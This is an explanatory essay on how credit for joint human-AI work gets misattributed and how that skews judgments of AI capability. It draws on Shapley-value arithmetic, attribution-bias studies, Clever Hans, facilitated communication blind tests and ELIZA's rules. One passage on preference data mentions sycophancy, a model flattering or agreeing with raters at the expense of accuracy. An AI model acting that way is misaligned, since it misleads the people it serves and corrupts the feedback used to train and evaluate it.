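# Misattributed credit in human-AI work and its effect on judgments of AI capability

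## What credit for joint work is, and how it differs from ability

Much of the work people do with artificial intelligence (AI) is joint. A person asks a question, a system generates a reply, the person corrects it or builds on it, and the result is a single essay or program. Anyone judging the AI from that result has to infer what each side contributed. Psychologists call this kind of inference attribution, and they have studied it among people since the 1940s. Attribution can be mistaken, which may lead to false beliefs about what AI can do.

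Suppose a student is stuck on a probability problem and asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot's first reply sets out a method that counts some cases twice. The student points this out, gets a corrected formula, does the arithmetic and reaches the right answer. This is decent evidence that this student and this chatbot can solve problems of this kind together. It is much weaker evidence of what the chatbot can do alone, because nobody knows whether it would have produced a correct formula without the student's remark. The student might also have solved the problem unaided in another ten minutes.

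*Joint work* is a result to which both a person and an AI system contributed. A *solo baseline* is how well one partner does the same task without the other, and a *marginal contribution* is the change in the result when one partner joins the other. A *capability judgment* is a belief or measurement of what an AI system can do under stated conditions, including how much human help it gets. For example, a chatbot may solve nine problems in ten when a competent student checks its steps, but repeating that figure without mentioning the student is misleading.

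### Dividing a joint result

The best-known rule for dividing a joint result comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve together and how they might split it. The rule, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, gives each partner their marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the partners could have joined. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this average as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

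Two partners can join in only two orders, so the formula for a person and an AI is short. Write *v* for the score that a given party or pair achieves:

AI's share = ½ × (v(AI) − v(neither)) + ½ × (v(both) − v(person))

The first term covers the case where the AI starts first and the person joins later, and the second covers the case where the person is already at work when the AI joins. The formula for the person's share is the same with the names swapped. The score of "neither" is a floor, usually zero or, on a multiple-choice test, the score from random guessing.

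Suppose that on some large set of problems the person alone solves 40%, the AI alone solves 30%, and the two together solve 90%, with a floor of zero. Then:

AI's share = ½ × 30 + ½ × (90 − 40) = 15 + 25 = 40 points

Person's share = ½ × 40 + ½ × (90 − 30) = 20 + 30 = 50 points

The shares add up to 90, as they should, and the AI's solo ability is 30. An observer who credits the AI with everything gives it 90, which is 50 points more than its share and 60 points more than it can do alone. A second observer, who divides the credit by the formula, gives the AI 40, which is its correct share but still overestimates its solo ability by 10 points.

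The extra ten points come from the collaboration. Had the two partners worked in separate rooms and pooled their answers, they would have solved at most 70% of the problems, and that only if they never solved the same one. At least 20 points of the joint score are therefore problems that neither would have solved alone, and the formula gives each partner half of those 20. With a floor of zero, the same formula can be written as follows:

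AI's share = v(AI) + ½ × (v(both) − v(person) − v(AI))

So a share equals solo ability only when the joint score is exactly the sum of the solo scores. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to measure the value of AI agents' skills, describes the general pattern that partners split any value they duplicate and gain from what they make possible together. The table adds two more invented cases to the first (all figures are percentages of problems solved).

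| Case | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Person's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners complement each other | 40 | 30 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Partners mostly overlap | 40 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| AI is far stronger | 40 | 90 | 92 | 21 | 71 |

In the last row, an observer who gives the AI all the credit estimates its ability at 92, which is only 2 points too high. But this is unfair to the person, who could have solved 40% of the problems unaided. An observer who divides the credit by the formula and takes the AI's share, 71, as its ability underestimates it by 19 points. Assigning credit fairly and estimating ability accurately are separate tasks, and doing one well can interfere with the other.

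Shapley's division is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the whole; partners who contribute identically get identical shares; a partner who never changes any result gets nothing; and if two sets of problems are scored together, each partner's share is the sum of its shares on the two sets. These conditions are reasonable, but someone could object that the even split of the 20 shared points follows from treating both orders of joining as equally likely. In practice, a person usually starts the work and then brings in the AI. Counting only that order, the AI's share rises to 50 and the person's falls to 40. Game theorists call divisions that weight the orders unequally "probabilistic values", and these are also arithmetically valid.

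*Misattribution of credit* means assigning a partner more or less credit for a joint result than a stated measure of contribution supports. Two people who use different measures can therefore disagree about credit without either being mistaken.

The bigger practical difficulty is that the formula needs both solo baselines, which observers rarely have. A single success is one draw from v(both) and doesn't measure how the person or the AI would have done alone. Once the person knows the answer, nobody can rerun the same work with that person and without the AI.

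There is some evidence, beyond invented examples, that solo scores don't reliably predict contributions. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, tested teams of language models, with no human members, on twelve datasets and with twelve methods of collaboration. They scored each model alone and then measured how far the team's result fell when they removed it. A positive figure meant that the model was contributing, a figure near zero meant that it was redundant, and a negative figure meant that the team did better without it. They sorted the results into 15 combinations of model pool and type of method. In 12 of these they found no statistically significant relation between a model's solo score and its contribution, and in the other three the correlation was weak, at most 0.29. They found no significant relation among the larger and more capable general-purpose models.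 Their measure, the marginal contribution to the full team, leaves out the solo score, whereas a Shapley share includes it as one of its terms and so would probably track solo ability somewhat more closely.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl, 2026) estimated people's individual ability separately from their ability to work with AI, and found that those who do best alone are not necessarily those who do best with AI. People who were better at inferring what the AI knows collaborated better, though they were no better at solving problems alone. Moment-to-moment shifts in a user's perspective-taking also predicted the quality of the AI's responses. This makes it harder to divide credit by reading the transcript, since a good reply from the AI may be partly due to the person who prompted it.

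### Which errors inflate and which deflate

An observer who credits the AI with the user's part will overrate the AI. In the student's case, the observer would believe that the chatbot caught the double counting. Users can make the same mistake if they forget that the decisive remark was their own.

Crediting oneself with the AI's part has the opposite effect. A student who remembers the corrected formula as her own idea will underestimate the chatbot's ability. In the worked example, a user who gave the AI no credit and took this as a measure of its ability would rate it 30 points too low. Outsiders can make a similar error when they hear that a person was involved and assume that the person did the hard part.

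Sometimes the overlooked contributor is software. The *test setup* consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model during a test. Engineers often call it a harness or scaffold. Crediting the model with work done by its setup inflates judgments of the model, although a judgment of the model and setup together may be accurate. The solo baseline is also hard to define because no model runs without some setup, so anyone describing what a model does "alone" needs to specify which minimal setup they mean.

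Earlier authors are the hardest contributors to account for. If a model outputs a proof that a mathematician published decades ago, a reader who mistakes it for a discovery will overrate the model's ability to solve problems that have no published solution. The Shapley formula is of little use here because measuring the earlier authors' contribution would require training the model again without their texts. In practice, people search the literature instead.

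### Credit among people

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people divide credit badly among themselves. Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, asked married couples how much responsibility each spouse bore for household activities such as making breakfast, shopping and taking important decisions. The two spouses' claims often summed to more than 100%, which meant that at least one of them had overestimated their share. Ross and Sicoly found a similar pattern in academic work, and other researchers found it in fund-raising and sport. This seems to happen partly because people concentrate on their own contributions. If users do the same with AI, they will give it too little credit. Researchers usually can't check for this by adding up both partners' claims, though, because only the human fills in a questionnaire.

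Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz studied a different mistake in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (1977). They paired university students for a quiz and randomly made one the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten challenging general-knowledge questions, and the contestant answered about four correctly. Questioners had an obvious advantage, since they could ask about whatever they happened to know and their own gaps never came up. Contestants nonetheless rated their questioners well above average in general knowledge and themselves well below. Observers rated the contestants as average and the questioners as exceptional. Only the questioners rated both as average. Similarly, when a company picks the problems for a demonstration of its own model, the model has something like the questioner's role.

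Researchers disagree about how much this experiment proves. *The Correspondence Bias* (Russell, 1992) collects the objections. When two other researchers asked about areas of knowledge that the quiz had not covered, observers rated the questioner and contestant almost identically, so they had not concluded that the questioner was cleverer in general. Four out of ten also looks like a failing mark to a student, and asking hard questions is some evidence of knowledge. In Russell's own experiment with 100 students, the effect disappeared when observers both learned that the experimenter had supplied the questions and saw the contestant get six right. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) reports a successful replication in Australia, but suggests that contestants may praise the questioner because modesty is good manners.

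A deeper objection is that the observers may have been reasoning well. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, worked out what an ideal reasoner would conclude about a museum visitor who puts money in the donation jar. They assumed that half of all visitors would donate without any outside pressure, and they measured generosity on a scale where the average is 0. Seeing the donation raises the estimate of the visitor's generosity to 0.39 if nobody is watching, to only 0.08 if a museum guide is watching closely, and to 0.75 if the visitor is broke and gives up lunch to donate. The same calculation gives a fair answer to the question about the student and the chatbot if an AI takes the visitor's place and human help takes the guide's. A success with a lot of help should raise one's opinion of the AI slightly, and a success despite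 misleading instructions should raise it a good deal.

The model also reproduced the pattern of an older experiment, in which readers thought that the writer of a pro-Castro essay leaned towards Castro even after learning that an instructor had assigned the position. The fit depends on assumptions about how strongly such an instruction binds a writer, which the modellers had to choose because the original experimenters had not asked. It therefore shows only that the readers could have been reasonable. Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, then tested the quiz itself in five studies and found that observers did take the roles into account and were surprisingly well calibrated about the size of the questioner's advantage.

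If that is right, telling people how much help the AI had will do more than warning them about bias. Even a reasonable observer will misjudge the AI if they estimate that help poorly, and outsiders often cannot see it. The two findings also predict opposite errors, since overclaiming by users would give AI too little credit, while overlooked roles and hidden help would give it too much. Experiments on shared writing have since measured which error people make.

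### Where the errors could matter

Credit most directly affects trust. A student who believes the chatbot found the double counting may later rely on it in a subject where she can't spot such a mistake. If she takes the credit herself, she may stop using a helpful tool, or go into an exam overestimating what she can do without it.

Errors could also enter *preference data*, the records of which AI reply a person judged better out of two or more. Developers use these records to train and rank models. A rater who fills a gap in a vague reply from her own knowledge may credit the model with the result. If her contribution improves both replies equally, it cancels out when she compares them. Feng and colleagues rely on the same cancellation when they train a model inside a team. They compare the scores of several team answers to the same question, so whatever the other members would have scored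 without the model cancels out. The rater's contribution distorts the comparison when it favours one reply over the other. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, could plausibly cause this, because a reply that repeats the rater's own opinion may seem insightful to her.

The third place is capability assessment, from benchmark scores to announcements that an AI has solved an open problem. Buyers and governments act on these claims, mostly without having seen the work. If a report gives the joint score but leaves out the person, the test setup or the earlier literature, even readers who reason well cannot recover the missing information.

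## Clever Hans and facilitated communication: answers supplied by the questioner

An honest helper may leave his help out of an account because he doesn't know he gave any. The classic example is Hans, a horse that a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten showed daily in a Berlin courtyard in 1904, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also seemed to count the people present, spell words with a number code, work out calendar dates and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

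Many people suspected secret signals, but Hans also answered strangers while his owner was away. One of them was Schillings, a well-known zoologist and traveller who had arrived as a sceptic and had no obvious reason to cheat. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men investigated, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager who knew how trainers direct animals. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) includes their report alongside Pfungst's own later experiments.

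The thirteen asked only whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. They concluded that he was not, partly because of the character of von Osten and Schillings, and partly because the circus manager, who knew the usual signals, had watched for them and seen none. They also ruled out unintentional signals of the familiar kinds, since the manager would have spotted those too. Many readers took this to mean that Hans could think, a question the group had not tried to answer. Stumpf still thought an unknown kind of signal possible, but he expected something like a faint whisper, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager missed.

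### Pfungst's experiments

Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf at Berlin's Psychological Institute, ran the main tests that October and November, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. He made friends with the horse, and Hans soon answered him as readily as he answered his owner.

Pfungst began by testing Hans with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. In one test, the experimenters showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. In another, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered a second, and Hans had to add them, so only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame Hans's failures when the questioner didn't know it on tiredness or sulking.

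| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In one series, Hans tapped 14 when von Osten did not know that the card showed an 8, then tapped 8 after von Osten knew the number. Hans's few correct answers when the questioner did not know the number seem to have been luck. Some of these answers were 3, which Hans tapped so often that it was bound to be right occasionally.

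Shapley's formula can divide the credit for reading the numbers between the horse and the questioner. The questioner could read, so he would have scored about 100% alone. The horse scored 8% alone, and together they scored 98%. If the score with neither of them is zero, the horse's share is ½ × 8 + ½ × (98 − 100) = 3 points and the questioner's is 95, although admirers credited the horse with all 98.

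In one calendar test, Pfungst's team asked Hans for the weekdays of 14 dates, and he got four right although the questioner did not know them. The horse's keeper was present and had known those four. Hans failed on more distant dates, whose weekdays the keeper did not know. Pfungst concluded that nobody present should know the answer, since hiding it from the questioner alone is not enough.

Hans's admirers explained his failures with questioners who didn't know the answer by saying that he sensed their ignorance, lost respect for them and answered with nonsense. This would produce the same pattern as hidden signals, so Pfungst needed a test in which the questioner always knew the answer and only the horse's view of him changed. He fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right (6%) when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders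 in both cases, so discomfort did not cause the failures. In another 11 trials, which Pfungst recorded separately, he couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner.

In an earlier round of tests, von Osten had allowed only small blinders, and Hans kept straining to see past them. Hans scored 24% in 25 trials without a view of the questioner, 82% in 44 trials with one, and 72% in 39 trials where it was unclear whether he could see. Von Osten counted the unclear trials as trials without sight, which raised Hans's score without sight to 34 of 64, or 53%. Pfungst suspected that this way of counting was behind a Berlin newspaper's report that Hans could answer in blinders.

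Hans's accuracy dropped when the questioner stood far enough away, as one would expect if he relied on sight. The questioner usually stood within half a metre. Hans remained accurate up to three and a half metres, and then the number of correct answers suddenly fell by 60–70%. Beyond four and a half metres he got nothing right. Von Osten asked most of these questions himself, believing that the experimenters were testing the horse's hearing.

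Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten leaned further forward for larger numbers, which made Hans tap faster. Spectators had taken the speed as a sign that Hans knew he had many taps to make.

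Pfungst and his colleagues used stopwatches to check that the questioner's head moved before the horse reacted. When Pfungst or Schillings asked the questions, the watches nearly always showed the head moving first. The results for von Osten were much less clear. His head moved first in more than half the trials in only three of six series. Pfungst attributed this to how small von Osten's movements were, which is plausible but would be weak evidence on its own.

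Pfungst got stronger evidence by steering the horse on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps. Twenty-six such tests turned out similarly. He could also start the tapping by lowering his head, without asking anything.

To measure the movements, Pfungst later attached levers to people's heads in the laboratory and recorded the motion on a revolving drum. Across forty recordings of four people, the upward jerk averaged one millimetre. He estimated von Osten's at no more than a fifth of a millimetre, but only by visual comparison, since von Osten never sat in the apparatus.

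Pfungst also recorded his own progress with the horse. He got a correct 7 from Hans 53% of the time in the first half of his tests and 96% in the second half. Von Osten's success rate stayed near 90% over the same weeks, so the improvement came from Pfungst rather than the horse. Anyone who looked only at Pfungst's scores would have thought Hans was learning to count.

### Why honest questioners missed their own signals

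Pfungst gave the signals himself for some time before he knew they existed. He found that besides thinking of a number, he had to follow the taps with rising tension, as if willing the horse to reach it. When the horse did, the tension broke and his head moved. The effort gave him severe headaches in the first days. He was concentrating on the hoof and the count, so he had little attention left for the position of his own head.

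He then checked whether other people did the same. In the laboratory he played the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn stood beside him and thought of a number. All but two made the same kind of movement when he reached it. They could tell that he was watching them, but none worked out what he was watching for. When he later told some people what it was, they found such movements very hard to suppress.

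Von Osten's honesty was no safeguard, because he gave the signals unintentionally, and expertise did not help either. A questioner who knew the answer and cared whether the horse reached it was the kind of person who would produce the signal. Schillings had tried to distract Hans with various movements and, when this failed, concluded that the horse did not depend on sight. But the movements he chose happened to have no effect. Raising the head stopped the tapping, while sideways movements and hand gestures did nothing.

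When Hans first failed in the blinders, von Osten was astonished and furious with the horse. The next day he believed in Hans as firmly as before, and after hearing the results he forbade further experiments. His theories could explain every failure, so his confidence was a poor guide to what Hans could do.

Hans did have a remarkable ability to see movements that a circus manager and thousands of spectators had missed, and he could react to them in about three-tenths of a second. His admirers were wrong both about which ability he had and about how much of the work he did.

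*Cueing* means passing information about the right answer to the party being tested, often unknowingly. AI researchers use the name of the horse Clever Hans for language models that succeed by picking up hints.

### Facilitated communication

Eighty years later, a similar mistake affected disabled people and their families. Rosemary Crossley, a teacher in Australia, developed a technique called facilitated communication for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that limited their speech. A helper steadied the person's hand or arm while the person typed on a keyboard. Trainers stressed that helpers must not influence the words. People who had never spoken appeared to type fluent sentences.

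Proponents of facilitated communication believed that many people with apparent learning difficulties had normal intelligence and a movement disorder that kept them from expressing it, according to a critical article in *Skeptic* magazine. If they were right, a steadying hand could make a large difference, so the idea was not absurd. Baker reports in *Facilitated Communication* that the technique became popular in the United States in the early 1990s and that thousands of people took workshops. She also reports that about 8% of the children typed accusations of sexual abuse, and only when a helper was assisting them. Families and courts therefore needed to know whether the child or the helper had written the accusations.

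Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues ran one of the first controlled tests of facilitated communication in the United States, at a residential centre for people with autism in New York State. They expected to confirm that the typing was genuine, according to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an essay on a website critical of the technique. The helpers firmly believed in it. The typists were the 12 most competent at the centre, and nine of them regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations with a helper's support.

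Wheeler and his colleagues showed the typists pictures of familiar objects and asked them to type the names. In some trials only the typist saw a picture, in some the typist typed without physical support, and in others the typist and helper each saw a picture, either the same or different. The abstract of their 1993 paper, reprinted in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, reports that when the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the helper's picture. Judges unfamiliar with the technique scored the answers. According to the critics' essay, there was no clearly correct response to the typist's own picture in a total of 180 trials.

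Showing the typist and the helper different pictures is a more informative test than hiding the answer from the helper. If the helper sees nothing and the typed answer is wrong, the error could have many causes, including nerves. But if the typist sees a key, the helper sees a cup and the typed word is "cup", the word must have come from the helper.

Other researchers obtained similar results. Eberlin and colleagues (1993), whose abstract SUNY Cortland also reprints, tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training, keeping the questions hidden from the helpers. Some helpers had reported new abilities during training, but none of the 21 people showed unexpected literacy in the tests. In another experiment, summarised in a list called *Controlled Studies*, staff tested 11 people through activities much like their normal therapy. The typed answers were correct when the helper knew them.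 When the helper did not know the answer or could not see the keyboard, only three answers were even partly correct.

### Objections to the blind tests

Defenders of the technique object that autistic people often struggle to find words, especially under pressure, so a test may hide abilities they show in ordinary conversation. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?* replies that Wheeler's typists produced plenty of words, including spontaneous comments between tasks. The researchers had also let them get used to the room, given them breaks and kept the sessions short. Difficulty finding words could explain a blank page or a wrong word, but not why they typed the name of an object that only the helper had seen.

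Some defenders also consider such testing disrespectful, because it presumes that the person is incompetent. But the staff in Wheeler's study believed in their clients' abilities and wanted to prove them. Skipping the test can also be disrespectful, because a person whose helper writes the messages may lose control over where they live or which treatment they get.

A more serious objection is that some controlled studies had positive results. *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation* (Olney, 2001) lists several. In one, typists improved with practice at naming words they had seen while the helper was out of the room. In another, a boy answered questions about stories his helper had not heard. A third study found that 10% of the information typed had been unknown to the helpers. Even if this figure is accurate, the other 90% could have come from either party, and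 a reader of the typed text cannot tell which sentences belong to the 10%.

Olney designed her experiment to make blind testing less stressful. Nine people played a vocabulary game at their own pace, with four possible answers to each question and the screen turned away from the helper. Four of them did better than chance, scoring between 41% and 70% on their successful runs. But Olney could see the screen, the typist and the helper, and she conceded that accidental cueing was possible, though unlikely. The same weakness had let the keeper help Hans with the calendar. When the four successful players answered ten questions each without physical support, they got three, one, five and none right, where guessing would give two or three. They may have needed the support for physical reasons, so the low scores do not prove that they couldn't read. Olney did not claim that her study settled the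 matter.

More recent work has focused on where typists look. In 2020 Jaswal, Wayne and Golino recorded the eye movements of nine autistic people who pointed to letters on a board that an assistant held up. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles* notes that they pointed to about one letter per second and looked at most of the letters. This is some evidence that they were taking an active part. Hans, by contrast, never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to be counting, and made every effort to see the questioner. But someone following a cue to the next letter would also look at that letter before pointing. Kezuka (1997), quoted in *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, observed such cues when helpers' heads wavered and their eyes stopped near the correct answer. Eye tracking alone doesn't show whether typists are choosing letters themselves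 or following cues, but a test in which the assistant doesn't know the answer would.

Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report that successive research reviews found no empirical support for the claim that the typed texts came from the disabled person. A person who fails a blind test may still have thoughts to express, but what the helper typed is not evidence of those thoughts.

### The "Clever Hands" experiments

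The helpers in facilitated communication had typed whole sentences without recognising them as their own, which is harder to understand than Clever Hans's questioners moving their heads a millimetre without noticing. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked separately why people supply answers when they are trying not to and why they then credit someone else.

Researchers asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Some questions were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and others were obscure. Random answers should be right half the time, but the students got 82% of the easy questions and 54% of the obscure ones right. They knew their answers had not been entirely random, but they underestimated how many were right.

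In a second experiment, 60 students got 65% of the easy questions right, and offering a $50 prize for the most random answers did not lower the overall success rate. Students offered the prize thought they had got 52% of all the questions right, but they had got 64%. Students without the incentive estimated their scores fairly accurately. Wegner and colleagues are cautious about concluding that people cannot control the tendency to answer correctly, since a better incentive or better instructions might work. But when they explained randomness at more length to a separate group of 16, the group still got 64% of the easy questions right, well above the 48% for hard ones.

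To test how people assign credit, experimenters paired each of 19 students with a partner who was secretly working for them. The student's fingers rested on the "yes" and "no" keys, with the partner's fingers on top. The student's task was to sense the partner's unconscious muscle movements and press the key the partner wanted. Both wore headphones, but only the student heard the questions, so the partner had no answers to convey. The students got 87% of the easy questions right. On average, they credited the partner with 36% of the influence over the answers, and none gave the correct figure of zero.

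This average probably exaggerates the illusion. The true figure was at the bottom of the scale, so any uncertainty could only push the average up. The experimenters had also told the students that the partner would hear the questions and that the technique worked. A reasonable person given this false information might well give the partner some credit, much as Walker and colleagues' ideal observer would.

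The next experiment is more informative because it compared two groups. Wegner and colleagues showed 66 students an edited documentary that either promoted facilitated communication or debunked it. Those who saw the favourable film gave the partner 41% of the influence, and those who saw the debunking gave 24%. The first group was also more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before responding. Yet the film made no difference to how many questions they got right. (Even the second group had heard from the experimenters that the technique might work for people without disabilities, so its 24% is not pure stubbornness.)

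In the last experiment, some students tried to empathise with the partner without touching them. They still answered 94% of the easy questions correctly and attributed 32% of the influence to the partner, compared with 43% among students who did touch the partner. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

*Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues, 1998) reports an earlier experiment that came closer to real facilitated communication. The experimenters trained 40 college students with a commercial video and had them help a woman type. They described her as disabled and unable to speak, but she was working with them. All 40 students attributed at least some of the typing to her, and most attributed all of it. But 89% produced answers that matched information they had been given, most of which the woman did not know. Telling students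 about the controversy over the technique did not change how they responded.

In all these cases, the person who knows the answer supplies it without feeling that they are doing so, and credits the partner. Researchers disagree about why people don't feel their own contribution. Burgess and colleagues favour an *ideomotor* explanation, in which thinking about a movement can produce it without any intention. They found that students who responded more also tended to move a pendulum without meaning to. This explanation fits Hans's questioners well. Wegner and colleagues doubt that such small effects can account for whole sentences. They think that helpers type by ordinary voluntary action and infer afterwards who did it. That inference can go wrong when another person could plausibly have been the author.

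On either explanation, sceptical helpers may credit the partner more accurately but still supply the answers. The debunking film led students to give the partner less credit, but they kept supplying the answers at the same rate. To find out what the partner can do alone, an experimenter therefore has to make sure the helper doesn't know the answers, rather than rely on a warning.

### What blinding can and cannot detect

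The remedy is to keep the answer from everyone who could pass it on. Pfungst's experiments suggest that blind trials should alternate with informed ones, so that a failure cannot be blamed on a bad day, and that trials in which the blinding may have failed should be recorded separately. Wheeler's method of showing the facilitator and the disabled person different pictures can also show where an answer came from.

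Blinding the questioner detects leaked answers but not help in choosing or framing the question, because that help requires no knowledge of the answer. The student who pointed out the chatbot's double counting would have passed as a blind questioner, since she did not know the solution. A blind questioner can also avoid topics on which the partner does badly, or split a hard problem into easier ones. Von Osten asked visitors to keep to a certain vocabulary, and when Hans ignored questions in French, his admirers took this as a sign that his other answers were genuine.

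A questioner can also help by giving feedback. When von Osten sent Hans to fetch a coloured cloth, he often called out "Wrong!" or "Look, you!" as the horse approached the wrong one, and Hans moved on to the next. Hans succeeded in 37% of 103 attempts without such calls, and the calls raised the total to 54%. Von Osten knew which cloth he wanted, so blinding would have prevented this. But people can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one, for instance when a program crashes or a proposed solution doesn't satisfy the equation. Someone who rejects five bad answers from a chatbot and accepts the sixth has contributed to the result, even if they knew little at the start.

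To measure how much a person's guidance helps, an experimenter has to fix the questions and the number of attempts in advance, then compare the results with and without that guidance. Blinding the person to the answer cannot show how much they contributed to solving an open problem, because nobody knows the answer to begin with.

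## ELIZA, the 1966 program whose users supplied the meaning

Most conversations have no right answer that an experimenter could hide from one side, so working out what each party contributed means tracing where the words came from. This is rarely possible, but it can be done for ELIZA because its rules are short and published. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program, often called the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, had it play a psychotherapist, and stories spread of users who confided in it. The tendency to read feeling or understanding into a simple program is now known as the *ELIZA effect*.

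### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, divided the work between a general program and a *script*, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. The program handled each typed message as follows:

1. It read the message from left to right and looked up each word in the list of keywords. Each keyword had a rank, which was zero unless the script set a higher one. At a comma or full stop, the program discarded everything after the mark if it had already found a keyword, and everything before it if it had not.
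2. During the same pass it swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your" and "me" became "you".
3. It took the highest-ranking keyword and tried that keyword's *decomposition rules* in order. These are templates that cut a sentence into pieces, such as "any words, then *your*, then any words".
4. When a template fitted, the program applied a *reassembly rule*, which built a reply from some of the pieces, usually by adding a stock phrase. Most templates had several reassembly rules, and the program rotated through them to avoid repeating itself.
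5. If it found no keyword, it printed either a stock remark such as "Please go on" or a reply that it had stored earlier.

In the paper's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA finds no keyword before the comma, so it drops "Well". It then swaps the pronouns to get "your boyfriend made you come here". The highest-ranking keyword is "my". Its first template requires a family word such as "mother" and fails because the script does not list "boyfriend" as one. The second template accepts any sentence containing "your", and its first reassembly rule prints "your" and everything after it, so ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here".

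Because the keyword was "my", ELIZA also prepares a second reply for later. It picks one of four sentence frames at random and fills it in with the user's remark about the boyfriend. Twelve messages later, just after saying that their father is afraid of everybody, the user types only "Bullies." That word is not on ELIZA's keyword list, so the program prints the stored question, which asks whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend.

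ELIZA would have asked the same question if the user had typed "Tuesdays", since that word is not on the list either. The question looks insightful because it seems to connect a frightened father with a domineering boyfriend, but the user has to decide what the two men have to do with each other. The table divides up the words in four of the replies.

| What the user had just said | Words taken from the user | Words added by the script |
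|---|---|---|
| A boyfriend made them come | "your boyfriend made you come here" | none |
| He says they are depressed | "you are depressed" | "I am sorry to hear" |
| Their mother takes care of them | "takes care of you" | "Who else in your family" |
| "Bullies" | "your boyfriend made you come here" | "Does that have anything to do with the fact that" |

The script also contributed. Weizenbaum noted in *ELIZA* that people who talk about "everybody" often have a particular person or event in mind, so he ranked that word above "I". If a user said they felt that everybody had laughed at them, ELIZA could then ask who in particular they were thinking of. The question was perceptive, but Weizenbaum had thought of it before the conversation began.

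In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding an original printout of the program in Weizenbaum's archive and getting it running again on a simulated 1960s computer. The restored program reproduced the published conversation almost exactly.

### Why Weizenbaum chose a therapist

The DOCTOR script imitates the followers of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who often reflect a patient's statements back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

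Weizenbaum stressed that the patient is the one making this assumption. He thought that speakers, to keep feeling understood, credit their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, but that these are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he gave a more practical reason for having the program play a therapist, which was that he did not have to give it a store of knowledge about the world.

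*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes an interview in which Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to a guest at a cocktail party who gives a suitable reply to something they haven't fully understood. He said people do this all the time, and that it isn't cheating because nobody can check every point in a conversation.

Weizenbaum also expected that people would explain away odd replies only until their excuses piled up or contradicted each other, and would then decide that their partner was less clever than they had thought. ELIZA delayed that moment because its replies hid its lack of understanding. He argued that a better test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. ELIZA would fail that test. If a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, ELIZA cannot detect the conflict, because it discards almost everything he types.

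### What the stories about early users show

In the most famous story about ELIZA, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In another story, she was outraged to learn that he could read the logs. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In his 1976 book, he wrote that brief contact with the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

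These stories are mostly Weizenbaum's own recollections, and he published the best-known of them in a book warning against putting too much faith in computers. The stories leave out how many people tried ELIZA, how many found it dull and what the users thought was going on. According to Weizenbaum, his secretary knew it was only a program. Wanting privacy while typing about personal matters is reasonable, and she might have asked for the same while writing in a diary. His daughter Miriam later said he had mistaken a need to confide in someone for stupidity. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* quotes another daughter, Sharon, who remembered trying to trip the program up.

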